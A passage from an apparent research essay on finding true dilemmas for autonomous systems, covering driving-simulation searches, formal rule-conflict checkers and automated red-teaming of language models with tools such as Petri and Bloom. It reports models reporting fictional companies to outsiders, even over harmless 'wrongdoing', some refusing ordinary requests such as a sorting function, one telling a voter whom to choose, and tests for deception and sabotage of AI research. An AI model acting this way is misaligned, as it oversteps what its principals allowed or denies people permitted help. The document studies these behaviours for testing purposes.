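If the inner search finds a safe action, the scene is not a dilemma, at least within the simulation. But the search can miss a safe action that exists, and the result is a false dilemma, a scene that only looks like a dilemma. STRIVE's figures of 18% and 13% are therefore upper limits on the share of its collisions that the car could not have avoided.

Even a fairly good inner search can produce mostly false dilemmas. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 crashes had no way out, and the inner search misses a way out 10% of the time. It will correctly label all 50 as unavoidable, but it will also give that label to 95 of the other 950. About two-thirds of the crashes it labels unavoidable would then be avoidable, and people would spend time debating whom the car should hit in situations where it could have avoided hitting anyone.

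SaFeR's evaluation has the weakest inner search of the four because it makes only one attempt. A scene counts as solved if DiffusionPlanner gets through it. DiffusionPlanner solved 32% of the scenes from one rival generator, ADV-BMT, and Cui and colleagues conclude that most of ADV-BMT's collisions are "theoretically unavoidable". The result shows only that DiffusionPlanner didn't avoid them, since a different program, or the same one with a sharper swerve, might have.

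STRIVE searches more thoroughly, but it favours solutions that are probable under its model of ordinary traffic, so it may miss an emergency swerve, which ordinary drivers hardly ever make.

Learned feasible regions can be too small for a similar reason. Chen and colleagues point out that data from a car that always drives the same way cover only part of the true region. They therefore collected data from two driving programs and also ran one of them in aggressive traffic. Ruan and colleagues object that the resulting boundary still depends on what the driving software can do, so some states beyond it may be physically survivable. That seems plausible, because a network can hardly learn about escapes that neither program attempted. FREA's region also changed when the researchers altered the training settings, which they attribute to limited data. The FREA and SaFeR papers support their regions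 mainly with plots in which the infeasible area grows with speed, as it should, but these plots don't show that the boundary is in the right place.

ScenePilot's formula can underestimate or overestimate a car's ability to escape. It assumes that the vehicles keep closing at their current speed, so it underestimates the time left to steer if the car is also braking. It also treats braking and steering separately, although both use the same limited tyre grip, so it may treat an escape as possible when no real car could manage it.

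The outer search makes these errors more common. If it is rewarded whenever the inner search fails, it will drift towards situations that the inner search handles badly. In STRIVE, Rempe and colleagues took collisions that had a way out and tried many settings of their rule-based planner on them. In most of the head-on and rear-end scenes, the planner crashed with every setting because it couldn't change lanes, and the attackers had learned to exploit this. Testers who used that planner as their inner search would have mistaken these scenes for moral dilemmas, even though they had a way out.

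The obvious precaution is to use a quick inner search first, then recheck each find with a slower method that works differently, such as the solver that Yan and colleagues used on recorded crashes. In the example above, a second method that also misses 10% of escapes would reduce the 95 false finds to about 10 if the two methods' errors were unrelated. More than 10 would probably remain, because a narrow escape is hard for any method to find. People with driving expertise could review the remaining finds before anyone debates them.

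Some of the no-win situations that the search finds will be trivial, because one action is better for everybody than all the others. Among STRIVE's collisions, those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind were the most likely to have no solution, usually because the following driver was negligent. A search for high risk alone will return many such scenes, since a fast truck and a stationary car are enough to produce one. The outer search should therefore reward only scenes that also pass the earlier test for a dilemma. This needs no further simulations, because the search in the pseudocode has already saved the risk to each person from every action it tried.

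### Finding the last moment to escape

A no-win situation may disappear if the car acts earlier. To find the last moment at which the car could still escape, testers can restart the scenario from earlier points and rerun the inner search from each one. If the car could still escape at three seconds, it could also have escaped at two, by driving as it did until three seconds and then taking the same way out. So testers can try the middle of the scenario, discard the half that can't contain the last moment, and repeat. For an eight-second scenario divided into tenths of a second, this takes seven inner searches instead of eighty. The method assumes that the simulator repeats the same events when the car does the same things, and that the inner search doesn't miss an escape.

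FREA also reports the distance between the car and its attacker when the car first entered the infeasible region. In one simulated town, the average was 10.6 m for unrestrained attackers and 6.3 m for restrained ones. A longer distance suggests a more aggressive attack, in which the car ran out of safe options sooner.

The distance matters less than what the car could have known when it last had a chance to avoid the collision. If the danger was already visible then, the scene is an ordinary failure, even if nothing could have helped in the final second. In the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping out in front of a car at 50 km/h, the last chance to stop came about 0.35 seconds before the pedestrian appeared, when the car had no reason to brake.

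Tracing a scene back can also reveal an earlier choice between risks. The car may have been able to avoid the later danger only by braking sharply in front of a motorcyclist, or by waiting so long at a junction that drivers behind it began to overtake. Testers should run the risk test again on these earlier actions before concluding that the car could have avoided the dilemma.

### Avoiding dilemmas instead of resolving them

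Reuel and colleagues think engineers should try to avoid dilemmas rather than solve them, so their search returns the path to a dilemma as well as the dilemma itself. At each step on the path, the system might have done something else. If many paths begin with the car following a truck too closely, engineers can increase the following distance instead of deciding whom the car should hit.

This is the better remedy wherever it works. People disagree about whose safety should come first in a crash, but hardly anyone would object to preventing the crash if doing so has few drawbacks. Prevention also doesn't require the car to predict, in a fraction of a second, how badly each person would be hurt.

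Some dilemmas will remain because other people cause them without warning. The car on the bridge could have avoided the bus only by staying off two-lane bridges with oncoming traffic. Others will remain because avoiding them would mean giving up too much elsewhere. Rempe and colleagues' experiments illustrate how this can happen. When they adjusted their planner using dangerous scenes as well as ordinary ones, its collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in dangerous scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary ones. At those rates, the change would reduce total collisions only if dangerous scenes made up more than about 7.5% of driving, and in real traffic they are far rarer.

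The researchers avoided much of this problem by giving the planner a separate set of parameters for emergencies and training a network to decide when to use it. The share of dangerous scenes that ended in a collision then fell to 54.3%, with no increase in collisions in ordinary scenes. Better engineering can therefore reduce the drawbacks of avoiding collisions. Many of the remaining collisions were avoidable, but this planner still couldn't change lanes, so the figure doesn't show how many true dilemmas would be left if it could.

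Testers could measure that directly by rerunning each situation they find with modest changes, such as a speed 10 km/h lower, a longer following distance or an earlier lane change. They would record the smallest change that removes the dilemma without creating another. Engineers can make the change if a slightly longer following distance is enough, but if only a drastic change works, people should decide whether to accept it, and what the car should do in the dilemma if they don't.

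## Finding contradictions in written rules

Testers can search a system's rules for conflicts without a physics simulator. They can translate the rules into logic and have a program check them, or leave them in ordinary English and have a language model compare them.

### Rules with exceptions

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous Agent Rules* (2022) describes a way to turn broad principles into practical rules for robots and other automated systems. The results are known as SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. They have the form

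when *trigger* then *response* unless *exception*

and often include a time limit. When the user of a care robot asks for the curtains to be opened, for example, the robot should open them, unless the user is undressed. That exception has an exception of its own, because the robot should open the curtains anyway if the user is highly distressed.

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents N-Check, a method that translates such rules into logic and passes them to a satisfiability checker. A satisfiability checker is a program that either finds a way to make a set of logical statements true together or proves that there is none. For example, a rule that gives the robot 30 minutes to open the curtains becomes "for every request at time t while the user is dressed, the curtains open at some time u, where t ≤ u ≤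 t + 30".

Some rules contradict each other every time they apply, and a careful reader will usually notice. A situational conflict is harder to spot because it arises only in particular circumstances. A rule has a situational conflict if some sequence of events meets three conditions:

- the system has not broken any rule so far
- the latest event triggers the rule
- whatever the system does next, it will break at least one rule

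This resembles the nested search for driving scenarios, except that a logical proof can rule out every possible response at once, while a driving simulator can test only a limited number of manoeuvres.

### A conflict over the curtains

The following example adapts one by Feng and colleagues. (Their version bans opening the curtains when the user is dressed, which would be odd for a privacy rule, so the condition is reversed here.) The care robot has two rules:

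- when it calls for support, it must open the curtains within 40 minutes
- when the user asks for open curtains while underdressed, it must not open them for 30 minutes

| Minute | Event | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot calls for support | Open the curtains by minute 40 |
| 10 | The underdressed user asks for open curtains | Keep them closed until minute 40 |

At minute 10 the robot hasn't broken either rule, but the privacy rule now bans it from opening the curtains for all the time left before the deadline. It must either break the ban or miss the deadline. If the user had asked at minute 9, the ban would have ended at minute 39, leaving the robot a minute to open the curtains.

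N-Check looks for cases in which bans cover the whole period when an action is required. Checking only for this overlap makes the search manageable, but it misses what Feng and colleagues call transitive conflicts, in which no required action is directly blocked. The rules may therefore still contain situational conflicts even if N-Check finds none.

The robot could have avoided this conflict by opening the curtains in the first ten minutes. N-Check wouldn't show this because it treats the robot's past actions as fixed, so testers would have to trace the situation back as they would for a car. Opening them early would also have exposed the underdressed user, but the privacy rule allows that because it applies only after a request. The rules therefore have a gap as well as a contradiction.

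### Conflicts in nine sets of rules

Feng and colleagues tested N-Check on rules for nine systems, including a dressing robot, a hospital triage system and a self-driving car that gives priority to emergency vehicles. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the 233 rules in small teams, with between 15 and 39 rules for each system. The teams reviewed their rules by hand, and N-Check then analysed them in less than a minute per system.

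| Problem | Number found |
|---|---|
| Situational conflict | 20 |
| Redundant rule | 8 |
| Rules that stop the system from doing its job | 2 |
| Harmful behaviour that the rules allow | 38 |

These figures add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives a total of 62. The teams rejected six further reports, all about supposedly harmful behaviour.

Each conflict involved two or three rules. Eight of the 20 conflicts came from a system that monitors whether drivers are paying attention, and four came from the self-driving car. Three systems had no conflicts.

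Across all types of problem, 60% of the teams' changes added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% deleted one and 7% merged existing rules. Most of the new rules probably filled gaps, since gaps were the most common problem. The teams resolved conflicts mainly by refining and merging rules and definitions.

Everybody who wrote the rules also co-authored the paper, though none of them had developed N-Check. The results are still good evidence that N-Check finds conflicts careful people overlook, because the teams had already reviewed and agreed on their rules.

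People also have to understand a conflict before they can resolve it. LEGOS-SLEEC, the software that runs N-Check, originally listed every condition it tracked at every moment, such as whether the user was dressed. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) describe a new version that shows only the conditions mentioned in the conflicting rules, which removes more than 80% of the values. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each resolved one conflict with the old version and a different one with the new version. All four were faster with the new version, and their combined time was about 40% lower. The size of the improvement is uncertain because only four people took part and they used the two versions on different conflicts.

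*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes using a language model to explain conflicts found by a similar checker and suggest solutions. With the model's help, two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology resolved all the problems planted in a set of rules, but without it they resolved only half in the 25 minutes allowed.

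### Consistent rules can still be bad rules

A checker can confirm that a change removes a contradiction, but not that the change is a good one. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give an example involving a home robot with two rules:

- when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes
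- when somebody is lying on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless they don't agree, in which case don't call for 4 minutes

Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds within the next two minutes. The ban then covers the whole period in which the robot must call.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest removing the contradiction by shortening the ban to one minute, so that the robot can always call in time. But a person on the floor of a burning home may then have to wait up to a minute for the call, and someone who refuses help when there is no fire loses three of the four minutes of protection against an unwanted call. An exception for fires would be better for both people. The researchers later describe a similar safeguard that gives the smoke alarm priority.

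*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) applies LEGOS-SLEEC to a network of wearable medical sensors. It reports a conflict that arises when a patient withdraws consent to full tracking while the system is starting to monitor them outdoors. One rule then forbids outdoor tracking, while another requires it to be under way within five minutes.

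Two requirements experts and the system's engineer met to resolve the conflict. The engineer objected that stopping the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The group deleted the rule that restricted outdoor tracking and agreed that the system should anonymise the data and change how it transmits them. This removed the contradiction, but mostly by giving up what the patient had asked for, and no patients took part in the discussion.

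N-Check found no situational conflicts in an earlier set of rules for the same system. The new conflict appeared after the researchers added rules for what the system should do when a patient's consent changes. More detailed rules can therefore reveal conflicts that were already in the system's design.

### Nuance lost in translation

Formal logic requires more precision than people usually put into rules. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) translated 146 requirements for a dressing robot into 117 distinct formal rules, which took ten weeks and about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. Drawing on the expert's laboratory experience, they defined "timely" corrective action as action within 30 seconds. They defined detecting possible collisions with "a high level of accuracy" as a detection probability of at least 90%, so a robot could miss one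 possible collision in ten and still obey the rule. Whether that is acceptable is partly a moral question, but the formal rule makes it look like a technical setting.

Making rules precise can also create conflicts. One of the dressing robot's rules requires it to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately. Another requires it to use more than one means of communication before confirming a command if background noise is overpowering. In the formal language, "immediately" means at the same instant, which leaves no time for the extra communication, so the checker reported a conflict. Most people would probably take "immediately" to mean "without unnecessary delay" and see no problem. The checker also ignored the probabilities in the rules and ran out of time on several groups of rules.

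Vague conditions are another difficulty. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, object to treating "undressed" as a yes-or-no matter. They let the user give each type of clothing a value between 0 and 1 and choose the total needed to be considered dressed, though the robot still ends up with a yes or a no. In their example, a top counts for 0.4, trousers for 0.5 and a nightgown for 0.8, and the threshold is 0.8, so a top and trousers together are enough, but a top alone is not.

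### Checking rules in plain English

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) check rules without translating them into a formal language. They argue that formal languages lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must", which matter a great deal in documents about how language models should behave. Their program, VERISPEC, uses a language model to look for contradictions in OpenAI's specification for its models, the Model Spec.

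VERISPEC divides each rule into a condition P, which states when the rule applies, and a requirement Q, which states what the model must then do. Two rules are inconsistent if there is a possible situation s in which

P₁(s) and P₂(s) both hold, but no response satisfies both Q₁(s) and Q₂(s)

The situation s is called a witness. The rules must also have the same level of authority, because higher-level rules already take precedence under the Model Spec. Finally, the conflict must remain after the verifier accounts for the document's exceptions, examples and advice on trade-offs.

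The researchers used a coding agent to extract 405 rules, along with the passages needed to interpret them. Checking every pair would have required more than 80,000 comparisons, so VERISPEC sorts the rules by topic and authority into 32 groups of 5 to 26. The verifier, Claude Opus 5, examines each group five times. To report a contradiction, it has to describe a witness, explain why no response would satisfy both rules, and show that the rest of the document doesn't resolve the conflict.

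VERISPEC reported 13 possible contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them, or 38%. The whole search cost about $56. Xie and colleagues also tried simpler methods with the same model:

| Method | Reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 |
| Whole document given to a coding agent | 9 | 0 |
| Same groups of rules, without the required evidence | 221 | 3 |
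| VERISPEC | 13 | 5 |

Grouping the rules helped, but requiring evidence eliminated most of the false reports. Many of those involved conflicts that the Model Spec resolved elsewhere.

In one confirmed case, the Model Spec requires the model to obey applicable law and to tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons. If a local law required the model to omit some information and forbade it to mention the omission, the model could not follow both rules.

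Another confirmed case is less convincing. A mother describes behaviour that puts her child at risk, then asks the model to tell her that she isn't a bad mom. According to Xie and colleagues, one rule allows polite reassurance and another forbids flattery. But the model can obey both rules by not reassuring her, since the first rule only allows reassurance. This isn't a contradiction by the researchers' own definition, although the Model Spec could give clearer guidance. Without this case, the share of correct reports would fall to 31%.

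Xie and colleagues reported all five cases to the developers of the Model Spec, who responded positively and began internal discussions.

### Choosing between logic and a language model

A formal checker is the better choice for a robot with a few dozen rules about events it can detect. People accepted all 20 conflicts that N-Check reported but rejected 8 of the 13 that VERISPEC reported. N-Check can also find conflicts among three rules, whereas VERISPEC's definition covers only pairs. The comparison is a little unfair to VERISPEC, because N-Check started with rules that people had already translated into a formal language, and any translation errors wouldn't count as false reports.

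For a long document such as the Model Spec, using a language model is more practical than translating every rule into a formal language. Somebody can review 13 reports in an afternoon, but translating 405 rules could take months and would lose many of the distinctions that Xie and colleagues want to keep. Testers could combine the two methods by translating only the rules that the language model flags. The formal version would show which reading of the wording produces the contradiction, and people could decide whether that reading is reasonable.

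### Rare conflicts and missing rules

Neither method estimates how often a conflict will arise. Feng and colleagues note that each conflict they found depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions in the rules, and conclude that the rules conflict only in very limited circumstances. That doesn't follow, because fixing three yes-or-no conditions still leaves one in eight of all possible combinations, and those could be common in practice.

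Testers need data from outside the rules to estimate how often such a conflict will occur. Suppose that in each home with a robot, somebody falls and refuses help once a month, and the smoke alarm sounds once a month. If these events are unrelated, an alarm will sound in the two minutes after such a fall about once every 1,800 years in a given home, or five or six times a year across 10,000 homes. The real rate could be much higher, because somebody who falls while cooking may leave a pan on the stove.

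Both methods also miss dilemmas that the rules don't cover. Calinescu and colleagues point out that an unconscious person can't agree to an emergency call, so the home robot would never make one for them. No two rules contradict each other here, so the checker finds the problem only if somebody tells it that the robot must be able to call for help in such a case. Tests of how language models behave can reveal some missing guidance, though models may also disagree because they were trained differently.

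The same problem affects cars. If the only relevant rule for Goodall's car on the bridge is to brake when something blocks its lane, the car can obey by braking and hitting the bus, so a checker would find no conflict. To find such gaps, testers could take the dilemmas from a driving simulation and check which of the car's remaining actions the rules allow. If the rules allow several actions that endanger different people, somebody still has to decide between them.

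## Red-teaming language models for conflicts between values

A program that compares written rules can't find dilemmas that the rules never mention. Testers can look for those by giving a language model difficult requests and reading its responses. A popular model is used in far more situations than people have time to invent, so testers now have other models write most of the requests and read many of the responses.

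### One model tests another

Automated red-teaming usually involves three models. An auditor writes a situation and plays everyone in it except the target, which is the system under test. The target responds, and a judge scores the result. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher gives Petri a short instruction in plain English, for example to find out whether the target will deceive a user to finish a task. The auditor plans, sends messages, and invents tools, such as an email account, and their outputs. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The judge then scores each transcript for traits such as deception and flattery, and people read the worst transcripts.

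*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) is a companion tool that also invents the scenarios. The user describes one behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios, typically 50 or 100, designed to bring it out. The judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the share scoring 7 or more measures how readily the target behaves that way. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, where 1 would mean both ranked the transcripts in the same order.

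The choice of model that writes the scenarios can change the results. When Gupta and colleagues asked several models for political test questions, GPT-5's were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. A search for dilemmas would have the same weakness, so testers should use several models to write the scenarios. *AuditBench* (2026) also found that variety helps. It hid unusual behaviours in 56 language models and had an auditing agent look for them. The most effective tools used other models to generate a wide range of prompts.

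In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and combined it with Bloom. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* extends Petri to coding agents running in their real software. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

### When the judge has already decided

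People use these tools to find bad behaviour, and they normally assume that a good response exists. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 24 models on scenarios that each have a list of desired behaviours and a list of problematic ones. A judge using such lists would grade a response as pass or fail even in a no-win situation.

Anthropic tested whistleblowing by placing models in fictional companies, giving them routine work such as summarising documents, and hiding evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to report it to outsiders, especially if their instructions gave them a lot of freedom or the company's leaders were involved in the wrongdoing. A few did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Reporting the sugar is a failure, because the model could have just finished its work. Serious fraud is closer to a dilemma, because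 staying silent may leave people in danger, while a mistaken report may expose private information about innocent people.

Anthropic considers whistleblowing generally inappropriate for current models, partly because they often lack the full context. The policy is reasonable, but a judge that follows it will score all whistleblowing as misbehaviour, including cases that people might want to discuss. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added instructions about conflicts between professional duties and ethics, which makes the auditor more likely to produce dilemmas. But testers can recognise a dilemma only by comparing the responses the target could have given, much as the driving searches compare manoeuvres.

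### Requests that put two values in conflict

Zhang and colleagues come closest to doing this for language models. They started with 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 pairs at random from the roughly 5.5 million possible. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that nobody could answer without trading one value against the other.

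Many of these 150,000 requests were too easy, so the models also wrote two slanted versions of each, in which the user strongly favoured one value or the other. This would have made 450,000 requests, but the models refused to write some and left others incomplete, so just over 410,000 remained. One user wants a punchy paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, without caveats. Another wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, without a moral. Dangerous requests about biology and chemistry are underrepresented because the models often refused to write them, although some of the most serious conflicts may involve these topics.

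Twelve models then answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. To score the answers, Claude 4 Opus first described a range of possible responses to each request, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). It then matched each real answer to the closest description. The disagreement on a request x is

D(x) = max(SD₁, SD₂)

where SD₁ is the standard deviation of the models' scores for the first value and SD₂ is the same for the second. Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement as high if D was at least 1.5. If six models score 1 and the other six score 4, for example, D is exactly 1.5. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so this threshold guarantees that at least two models differ by three points or more. One unusual answer is rarely enough. If eleven models score 6, the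 twelfth would have to score 0.

More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models. The researchers then tested whether this disagreement indicated problems in OpenAI's specification. They drew 1,000 requests from each of three groups and had three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) compare the five OpenAI models' answers with the specification. An answer failed if most judges rated it non-compliant or couldn't determine whether it complied.

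| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passed | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some passed, some failed | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All failed | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

All five models failed nearly five times as often on requests where they disagreed strongly as on random requests. When requests were grouped by level of disagreement, the share that all five failed rose from 0.7% in the lowest group to 9.7% in the highest.

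### What disagreement shows

Disagreement between models helps narrow down the requests, but it seldom means that no acceptable answer exists. When the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the judges still passed at least one model's answer in 95% of cases.

Most often, some models passed and others failed. In most of these cases, the failing models probably just missed an answer that the others found. Answers that differ sharply from the rest are often ordinary mistakes too. For example, Grok 4 told an undecided voter to vote for Kamala Harris, and several Claude models refused to write a simple sorting function because the user needed it for an assignment. People don't need to deliberate about the sorting function, although some teachers may object to AI help with assignments.

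In the cases where every model passed, the specification allowed several answers. One user asked how to build tools for self-defence. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The more helpful refusal is clearly better. But if the permitted answers had protected different people, the same result would have revealed a real choice that the specification leaves open. Testers looking for dilemmas should therefore examine cases where every model passed as well as those where every model failed.

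Xie and colleagues, who search the specification's text directly, object that models may disagree for reasons unrelated to the specification. The models differ in training and ability, and outsiders don't know which version of the specification OpenAI used for each one. A defect can also stay hidden if every model resolves it in the same way. In one of their examples, a developer asks for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" that another program will read. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, while another requires it to point out the mistake. If every model translates the sentence and adds nothing, D will be low and the search will miss the contradiction.

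Testers can find out whether a text causes a disagreement by changing the text and keeping the models the same. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, did this with definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. They gave six models the same real conversations twice, once with a paragraph defining the category and once with a document that settled many borderline cases (the one on harassment is over 300 lines long). With the short definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000. With the long ones, pairs of the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000, and in one comparison disagreement fell by a factor of 57.

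The wording evidently caused much of that disagreement. Ability also mattered, since even with the long definitions, the smallest GPT-5.4 model disagreed about ten times as often as the larger ones. Both explanations are partly right, at least for sorting conversations into categories. The result may not fully apply to the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, which had learned from a specification during training and were not given it during the test.

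Berlin and Swanda also warn that models from one company share biases, so their agreement doesn't show that a text is clear. This is a reason to compare models from several companies. Only OpenAI's own models are supposed to follow its specification, but testers could give the specification to other companies' models and ask them to follow it.

More detailed wording removes disagreement by specifying an answer, and that answer can be bad. For example, a rule that models must always report fraud would make them agree about the fictional company, but a mistaken report would still harm the innocent people it names.

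### When every model fails

A request that all five models fail looks more like a no-win situation, and chance explains few of these cases. Where the models disagreed strongly, at least one failed on 82.1% of requests. If all five were equally likely to fail and did so independently, each would have to fail about 29% of the time to produce that rate. All five would then fail together on only about 0.2% of requests, compared with the 5.1% observed. The shared failures must have a common cause, but that could be a contradiction in the specification, a habit the models all learned in training, or a mistake that the judges repeat.

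One of Zhang and colleagues' examples suggests a shared habit of refusing. A user asks for an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, and all five OpenAI models refuse. The researchers argue that this breaks the specification's rules that no topic is off limits and that models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. They point out that, under the specification, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. If they are right, an acceptable answer existed and none of the models tried it, though this is debatable because the essay's claim is false and the specification also values accuracy. Either way, the five refusals test only one kind of answer. Five failures are stronger evidence that no acceptable answer exists when the answers differ widely, because the models have then tried more of the possibilities.

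The judges are another source of error. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48% while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro objected to about 36% each. Any two judges agreed on about 72% of answers on average, but with these rates of objection they would have agreed on about 52% by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 0.42 is moderate agreement, since 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The judge o3 accepted the curriculum because everything in it was true, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected to the omissions. The results also depend heavily on how the judges' opinions are combined. In the band with the most disagreement, the share of requests that all five models failed rises from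 9.7% to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to count as a failure.

If the 5.1% holds for all 26,295 requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, about 1,300 of them have no passing answer. Zhang and colleagues describe convincing examples of contradictions among such requests, but they don't report how many have no acceptable answer.

Testers could estimate that number using the range of responses that Claude 4 Opus has already described. It wrote seven descriptions for each of the two values, so a model could write 14 full answers to each request, or about 19,000 in total, and the judges could check them all. Testers should add answers that these scales may leave out, such as asking the user a question or doing only part of the task. For the paragraph about cloud costs, the model could write that moving may cut costs by up to half and tell the user why it left out the guarantee.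 That would probably satisfy everybody except the user, who might still prefer it to explaining a failed guarantee to the board a year later.

Trying more answers also gives the judges more chances to pass a bad one. If they accept 10% of bad answers and these errors are unrelated, at least one of 14 bad answers will pass in 77% of true no-win situations, and the search will discard those situations. A person should therefore read the passing answer before anyone discards the request. This takes much less time than reading all 14.

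### Refusing as an action

Refusing is to a language model much like what braking in a straight line is to Davnall's car. It is nearly always possible and often right, but it can still hurt somebody. A search that used only Anthropic's list of absolute prohibitions wouldn't find any no-win situations, because refusing always satisfies that list. But Anthropic also warns that too much caution has "serious costs".

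Some of the company's examples show how a refusal can do harm. Somebody who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix may want to avoid an accident, and a refusal leaves them without the warning. A worried parent may ask what tactics predators use to approach children, and a refusal makes it harder to recognise the signs. Neither case has to be a dilemma, because the model can give safety advice that is of little use to anyone with bad intentions. But the examples show that testers can't treat refusal as risk-free. Storyboard18, an Indian news site, reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to direct people to emergency services or give basic safety information when somebody's life is at risk, so in some cases a bare refusal even breaks a rule.

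The opposite mistake is to treat helpfulness as an absolute rule, which would turn every request for a weapon into a no-win situation. Testers should check whether the harm from a refusal exceeds a threshold, as they would for any other action.

Refusals also differ. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between flat rejections, firm ones with an explanation and soft ones that offer alternatives. When a user asked for a viral meme to attract teenagers to vaping, some models refused and others wrote one about quitting. When a grieving user asked for a birthday letter in the voice of their late father, three Claude models declined but offered sympathy and praised the user's success at medical school. A search that records both that reply and a one-line rejection only as "refused" would miss a difference that would likely matter to the grieving user.

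When a model works as an agent, stopping partway through a task can also do harm that refusing at the start would not. Suppose it is moving patients' records between two hospital systems and discovers halfway through that some patients never consented. If it stops, a doctor may find half of a record in each system, but if it continues, it moves more data without consent. Testers should therefore include undoing the work, pausing to ask somebody, and finishing only the safe part as separate actions. Asking somebody will often solve the problem, unless nobody is available in time.

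### Dilemmas made to order

Some researchers make existing dilemmas harder. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios for testing how well language models reason. In about three-fifths of them, the model advises a person, and in the rest it makes the choice itself. Many come from existing collections of everyday dilemmas and AI safety dilemmas. The researchers had a model expand these with details that made the choice harder. Other scenarios start from published ethics cases, debate competitions and news stories.

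The benchmark doesn't reward a particular conclusion. Fifty-three experts, most of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, such as whether a response identifies everyone affected. To check that the criteria were neutral, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios. The two sides scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, with no statistically significant difference. This suggests a useful test for a search, because a situation is more likely to be a dilemma if knowledgeable people can argue well for different actions. The evidence is limited, though, because 30 scenarios is a small sample and skilled writers can often make a decent case for a bad option.

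A language model can run a rough version of the same test. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses language models to check that the two sides of each generated scenario conflict, are about equally defensible, and use equally persuasive language. This should remove many lopsided cases before people see them. However, the models that wrote the scenarios and the models that judged them were all from OpenAI, so they may apply similar standards for what is defensible.

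Both methods compare two given sides, but real users rarely limit a model to two options. Prompting for a harder dilemma can produce one just by ruling out the sensible alternatives. One experiment in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) does this openly, forcing a binding choice between two options under time pressure. That is a fair way to study which value a model puts first, but it doesn't show that the model would ever face only those options.

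*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models without forcing them to choose. The models compared pairs of values, then responded to dilemmas about AI risk with two possible actions each. They could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When comparing values in the abstract, every model used these answers at least 48% of the time, and some used almost nothing else. In the dilemmas, some Llama models still chose an action in most cases, while small Mistral models hardly ever did. Forcing a model to choose can therefore make a weak or uncertain preference look firm.

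An answer of "depends" is also useful in a search, because testers can ask what it depends on. If one more fact would settle the matter and the model could get it by asking the user, the situation isn't a dilemma. The case is worth keeping if the model can't get the fact in time, or if people still disagree once they know it.

Real conversations would be a better starting point than generating harder dilemmas. Zhang and colleagues took their values from real conversations, but paired them at random and used invented requests. Testers could instead apply the same disagreement measure to requests that people have sent. WildChat, from which Berlin and Swanda took conversations, contains about a million exchanges with ChatGPT. If only one in a thousand involved a serious conflict, it would still contain about 1,000 cases. Because most people ask for ordinary things, this search would need more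 computing for each conflict found than generating dilemmas directly. It would also miss situations that nobody has met yet, including those that arise only once models have new tools. Generated scenarios are still the best source for these, provided that testers leave open every option the model would have in practice.

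## Checking that a found situation could really happen

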